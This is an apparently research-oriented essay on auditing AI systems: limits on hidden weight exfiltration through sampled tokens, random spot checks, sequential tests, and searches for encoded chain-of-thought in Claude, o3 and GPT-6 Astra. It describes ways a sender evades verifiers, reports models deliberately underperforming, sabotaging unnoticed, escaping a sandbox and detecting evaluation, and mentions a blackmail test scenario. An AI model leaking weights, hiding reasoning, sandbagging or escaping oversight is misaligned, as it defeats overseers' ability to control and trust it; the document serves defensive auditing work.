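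The verifier has to accept mismatches that noise could explain, so it estimates how likely noise is to make the sent token overtake the expected one. If the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 0.1, a token that trails by 0.01 would overtake 47% of the time, while a token that trails by 1 would do so less than once in a trillion times. A token is admissible if its estimated likelihood of overtaking is above a chosen threshold.

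If the verifier accepts only admissible tokens, a sender can convey at most log₂ n bits at a position with n admissible tokens. Suppose 980 of 1,000 positions have one admissible token and the other 20 have two. The verifier would accept 2²⁰ different replies, so the reply can carry at most 20 bits under any code, or 0.02 bits per token. A sender who tries to convey a random 30-bit secret in this reply succeeds with probability at most 2²⁰/2³⁰, or about one in a thousand.

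For Qwen3-30B, the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check how highly the model ranked each token before adding the random numbers, and sort tokens into three classes.

| Class | Condition | Bits counted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Noise could explain the token | log₂ of the number of admissible tokens |
| Suspicious | Noise is an unlikely explanation, but the model ranked the token near the top | 3 |
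| Dangerous | Noise is an unlikely explanation and the model ranked the token lower | About 17 |

The tests covered two Llama models and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B, the limit on hidden capacity was below 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token. The abstract gives this rate as 10⁻², apparently omitting the percent sign. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the results slightly.

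The maximum here is log₂ of the vocabulary size, or 17.2 bits per token, so 0.5% of it is 0.086 bits. The advertised 200-fold slowdown is relative to a sender who can send any token, which would produce gibberish. A sender who imitates honest text can't hide more bits per token than the entropy of that text. If that entropy were 1 bit per token, verification would slow the sender down by a factor of about 12.

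The calculation also leaves out the information a sender can encode by choosing where to put suspicious tokens. It includes only 3 bits for each suspicious token. If the verifier tolerates suspicious tokens at 0.5% of positions, the choice of positions could add as much as 0.045 bits per token.

The limit is much lower if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues approximate their measurements by assuming that 2% of positions offer two tokens. The sender can then convey little more than 0.02 bits per token, provided it can't search through many possible replies for ones with more free positions. They also propose a stricter design, in which the sender must commit to each token before receiving the random numbers for the next. Their formula gives a weaker limit of 0.86 bits for this design because it treats a forced token as always wrong. A forced token is right by chance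 half the time, and correcting for this lowers the limit to about 0.0003 bits.

### What could leave in a month

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, round the measured limit to 0.1 bits per token. For a service that writes 10 billion tokens a day, this allows

10¹⁰ tokens × 0.1 bits × 30 days = 3 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or 3.75 gigabytes a month. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 22 years, compared with 47 days if the sender could use all 17.2 bits per token. But a 256-bit encryption key needs only 2,560 tokens, so the limit protects large files and not small secrets.

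A limit on hidden bits per token also protects less as traffic grows. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 processors that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, the cluster could leak 40 megabits every second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) later found similar limits for ordinary prompts, between 0.067 and 0.119 bits per token across six models. The slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when an attacker also chose the prompts.

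### Checking a random fraction

Checking only some replies adds an allowance to the monthly limit rather than multiplying it. The allowance covers replies in which the sender ignores the limit and hopes that nobody checks. If the auditor checks each reply with probability f, the chance of missing all m tampered replies is (1 − f)ᵐ. To keep this chance above 1%, the sender can tamper with at most about 4.6/f replies.

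Suppose each reply in the example has 500 tokens, so the service writes 600 million replies a month and each tampered reply can carry up to 8,600 bits. If the auditor checks one reply in 10,000, the sender can tamper with about 46,000 replies, which together carry up to 50 megabytes. This raises the monthly limit from 3.75 to 3.8 gigabytes, although the auditor has checked only 60,000 replies.

By the same formula, if the sender tampers with a share r of replies, the auditor needs about 4.6/r random checks for a 99% chance of catching at least one tampered reply.

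| Share tampered with | Checks needed | Fraction of 600 million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.6 million | 1 in 130 |

The number of checks depends on the share of outputs that are tampered with, not on total traffic, so a larger service can check a smaller fraction of its outputs. These figures assume that a check always detects tampering. If a check detects it only one time in ten, the auditor needs ten times as many checks.

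False alarms also raise the number of checks an auditor needs. If each honest token independently has a 0.01% chance of being flagged, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain a flagged token, so 459 checks would produce about 22 false alarms. An auditor who wants to see at least 100 tampered replies before acting needs 12,460 checks when 1% of replies are tampered with, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

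Spot checks also detect a leak only after it has started. If the large cluster used every token to send weights, it would send out a one-terabyte model in about 19 minutes. The auditor has to find the tampering and cut the connection within that time, or hold replies back until the verifier has sampled them.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient sender keeps its mismatches within the normal noise, so the auditor has to combine evidence from many replies without eventually accusing an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports honest mismatch rates of 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens on four models. Between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. Raising an alarm at the first dangerous token under the three-class rule falsely flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 replies.

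Their own test looks for replies with a mismatch where the expected token was well ahead of the runner-up, since noise seldom causes these. The auditor first measures how often such replies occur on an honest server and sets q to a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The evidence starts at 1. After each reply, the auditor multiplies it by 1 + λ(1 − q) if the reply contains such a mismatch and by 1 − λq if it doesn't, where λ depends only on earlier replies.

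For example, if q is 0.2 and λ is 2, the factors are 2.6 and 0.6. On an honest server the factors average at most 1, so, as in the sequential test for colluding agents, the evidence has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for a bad estimate of q limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 1%. If a compromised server produced such mismatches in 60% of replies, the evidence would reach 200 after about 14 replies. The full test averages the evidence for seven different margins.

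When the sender didn't know the seed, the test caught them after a median of 6 to 14 replies, at hidden rates of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. A sender who knows the seed can restrict changes to positions where two tokens are almost tied. The table shows how often the test caught such a sender.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
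| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models have more honest mismatches at wide margins, and a sender can hide data among them. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sender could leak about 2,100 bits in 250 replies without triggering an alarm, enough for eight encryption keys. The percentages come from reshuffling one set of 250 test replies per setting, so they don't show how much results would vary on new traffic. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if future prompts and hardware resemble those from the trusted period.

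### Removing the noise

If regeneration were exact, every position would have one admissible token and the limit per token would be zero, leaving only the allowance for unchecked replies. In *EigenAI* (2026), all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of processor matched bit for bit, but using a different type changed the model's scores by about one part in ten million. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that releases tokens only after checking them and redoes any that are inconsistent. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software for exact reproduction on a large production model, apparently with little loss of speed.

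The auditor can sometimes verify which model ran without having its weights. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a server proves cryptographically that it ran the registered model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one inference took 13.9 hours, while checking the proof took 46 seconds. The proof covered five of the computation's 163 parts. If the server falsifies one part and the auditor picks five at random, the auditor has a 3% chance of catching it per inference.

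*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) extends random checks to two parties that don't trust each other's hardware. One party challenges the other to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. As with cross-entropy upper bounds, the better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain.

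### What the auditor has to trust

The limit holds only if the verification server runs the right weights and code, the log is complete, and the sender can't predict which replies the auditor will check. The sender must also have no control over the seed. A sender that chooses its own seeds can try about a thousand and send the reply that encodes the next ten bits. Every token in that reply would still match when the auditor regenerates it.

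A server can also leak information without changing any token. For example, it can fake a hardware failure to cut a reply short at a chosen point. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one failure in a reply of up to 8,000 tokens conveys at most 13 bits. At a normal failure rate, the large cluster they consider could leak about a kilobit a day this way. The timing and order of network packets can carry far more unless a device at the boundary standardises them.

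### Hiding in the weights

Regeneration catches a sender who interferes with sampling, but not a model whose own weights produce the hidden content, because the trusted copy has the same weights and writes the same reply. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

Suppose a prompt contains a customer's private file and the model has learned to signal one bit of it through the parity of its wordings. When the auditor regenerates the reply, the hidden signal is reproduced too, so every token matches and the measured capacity for tampering is zero, although the reply reveals the bit. Even exact regeneration would miss encoded reasoning and the trading agents' signals through first letters for the same reason.

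"Trusted weights" therefore means that the auditor knows which weights the server should be running, not that those weights behave honestly. Checking the outputs with a different model would not solve the problem, because two honest models also produce different wording.

Verification makes other tests of the weights more reliable, because the auditor no longer depends on log-probabilities that the service reports. In regenerating the replies, the auditor calculates the probabilities and confirms, within the measured limit, that the deployed system sampled from them. The auditor can then look for a code in the model itself, for instance by changing the secret in the prompt while keeping the seed fixed.

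## Observation: what evaluators report about frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both looked for encoded reasoning in recent models and report finding none. The strength of this evidence for an auditor depends on how much text the companies examined and which codes their tests would have detected.

### Paraphrasing the reasoning and retraining

In 2025 Anthropic published a test for codes that depend on a model's choice of words. If such a code helps a model solve problems, a copy that learns from paraphrased reasoning should do worse than one that learns from the original.

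1. Collect 10,000 mathematical reasoning traces that led to correct answers, written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each trace in a standard format.
3. Take the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has not yet learned to reason at length. Train one copy on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the copies' accuracy on 1,500 answers to competition mathematics problems.

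The two accuracies differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, whereas written reasoning as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50 points. Copies that learned to answer immediately, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the benefit came from the content of the traces and not just from the extra computing time.

The researchers used this gap to set a rough limit on how much a hidden code could add to the score. If paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any such code, the code added at most five times the gap, or 7 points. Sampling error loosens this limit. If both copies scored around 80% on independent answers, the true gap could be as large as 4.3 points at 95% confidence, which would raise the limit to about 21 points. Even then, most of the benefit of reasoning would come from content that survives paraphrasing.

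The assumption about a fifth is harder to check, because paraphrasing may destroy all of a code or none of it. Suppose a trace stores one bit in the parity of forty wordings, as in the 40-bit example. A paraphraser that redraws even one wording at random erases the bit, but one that always replaces each wording with its own fixed synonym preserves it. The retrained copy can then learn the code in its new form.

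A small gap could also occur if the model hid a code in the meaning of the text. For example, the code could be which of two equally good methods the model tries first, a choice that a faithful paraphrase keeps. The code might also have helped the original model learn during reinforcement learning without being necessary afterwards. Finally, the traces came from a model that was allowed to write at length, so it had little need to compress its reasoning.

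A large gap wouldn't prove there was a code, either. When the researchers paraphrased the traces in separate chunks, the copies did slightly worse, but these paraphrases also had a less consistent style. Randomly deleting 20% of the words hurt a smaller model much more, with no significant difference between original and paraphrased traces. Damaged text is apparently hard for base models to imitate.

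Paraphrasing while the model is still reasoning would avoid retraining, but it can distract the model. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even without any paraphrasing.

### The test on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reports a similar test in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its ability to solve mathematics problems. Anthropic concludes that, in this domain, the model doesn't rely on information in its reasoning text that people can't read.

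Anthropic claims that if a model's reasoning text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the text probably isn't helping the model reason about that topic. Any such reasoning must then happen inside single forward passes, which limits how sophisticated it can be. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a full account of how it reaches an answer.

Anthropic believes, however, that Mythos Preview benefits slightly from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. Each filler token gives the model another forward pass, but the passes can't build on each other as written steps do. In the 2025 experiments, filler gave a smaller model no advantage over answering immediately.

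One reason for caution is that, because of a technical error, the code that computes rewards had access to the model's reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Rewarding or penalising reasoning text can teach a model to disguise it, as Skaf and colleagues showed with forbidden strings. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

Anthropic also tested whether models could take a specified harmless action at a chosen low rate, an ability that would help a misbehaving model evade detection in an audit. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do so when the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness, but Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic settings, every model stopped taking the action. This is mildly reassuring about rare signals that a model must time itself, but not about signals triggered by a rare prompt. Anthropic also could not rule out that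 a model had deliberately done badly.

### Odd words in o3's reasoning

The best-known candidate for a code in a real model is the vocabulary of OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI of models that secretly break rules, brought it to light. According to the news site The Decoder, words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared in the reasoning far more often than in ordinary web text. Some odd words had fairly stable meanings, such as "watchers", which often meant human overseers. Others changed meaning from one passage to the next, and cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions" were common.

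*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* covers a total of 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments. More text would make the estimates of the words' frequencies more precise, but it would not explain those frequencies. Web text is also a poor reference distribution for a model's reasoning.

The words might carry content that helps the model, act as filler that gives it more forward passes, or be a useless habit left over from training. One researcher later examined versions from before safety training and saw less of the extreme repetition, which suggests that safety training contributed to it. That doesn't show the words are useless, since training can also produce a useful code.

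Editing the traces would distinguish between these explanations better than counting words. An auditor could stop the model partway through its reasoning, change the unusual words, and let it continue to an answer. The table shows the expected effect on accuracy.

| Edit | Habit | Filler | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the odd words with neutral ones of equal length | No change | No change | Falls |
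| Delete the odd words | No change | Falls | Falls |

The auditor should make the same edits to ordinary words as a control, because unfamiliar text can distract a model. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions takes about 1,570 cases per version. If accuracy falls, the auditor could also check by moving an odd phrase into a trace for a different problem. A phrase that works as a code should push the answer in a predictable direction, rather than only making it less accurate as a distraction would. If nothing changes, the words might still affect behaviour the auditor didn't measure.

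### From "not found" to "bounded"

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company has "not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning" (CoT stands for chain of thought) in GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model. The model's system card uses the same words. OpenAI takes this to indicate that the risk of evading monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

That inference requires an upper limit on how much disguised reasoning could have gone unnoticed, and only the oldest of the three searches below provides one.

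| Model | Data given | Detection limit given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early version) | 10,000 traces and 1,500 test answers | Roughly 7 points of accuracy | Bounded for mathematics, if paraphrasing destroyed a fifth of any code |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None in the risk report | None in the risk report | Not found in mathematics |
| GPT-6 Astra | None in the safety overview | None in the safety overview | Not found |

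OpenAI mentions simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but it used them to compare how often two models misbehaved, not to look for codes. If it had searched one trace from each task and found no codes, at most about one trace in 18,000 could contain one, at 95% confidence, assuming that the tasks were independent and the search would recognise every code. If the search would recognise only one code in a hundred, the limit would be about one trace in 180.

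But OpenAI also found that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write incriminating things there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

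### Harder problems with no written working

A model that can reason without writing anything down does not need to hide its reasoning in a code. The clearest measurements of this ability come from the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 study by Taylor and colleagues. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the news report gives neither the number of problems nor a margin of error.

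A separate estimate supports the size of the jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks to estimate the task length, measured in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to take until the end of the decade to reach 30 minutes.

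OpenAI found that part of this trend comes from better base models, and draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. If so, Astra can take more sequential steps in one forward pass. Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview would still apply to such a model, but it would rule out much less.

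The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models omit such content on their own.

In another experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Unwritten reasoning therefore seems most useful to a model when the misconduct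 is short.

Observation can also change the outputs an auditor samples. In one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. 凤凰网科技 reports OpenAI's finding that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An auditor who collects more traces under such conditions only measures the model's behaviour under observation more precisely.

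### Computation that leaves no trace in the text

If two models give every possible output the same probability on every prompt, an auditor can't learn from any number of outputs that only one of them internally considers whether it is being tested. Seeing log-probabilities, choosing prefixes or regenerating outputs doesn't help either.

Evidence of computation that doesn't appear in a model's output has to come from inside the model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. Anthropic also used a system that translates activations into words, and The Decoder reports that the translations suggested the model was aware of a test. A second network checks each translation by trying to reconstruct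 the activations from it. This rewards translations that preserve information, but a plausible translation may still misdescribe what the model computed.

Most hidden computation eventually affects the output, if only by making an answer correct. An auditor can therefore use samples to measure what a model achieves without writing out its reasoning, as the institute did. But each success shows only that the model can do at least that much, and a safety argument depends on what it can't do. If a model fails all of 300 randomly chosen problems of a given difficulty, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it would solve fewer than 1% of such problems under the same conditions. This puts an upper limit on the model's ability only if it was trying, and OpenAI found that Astra can underperform on purpose without being caught.
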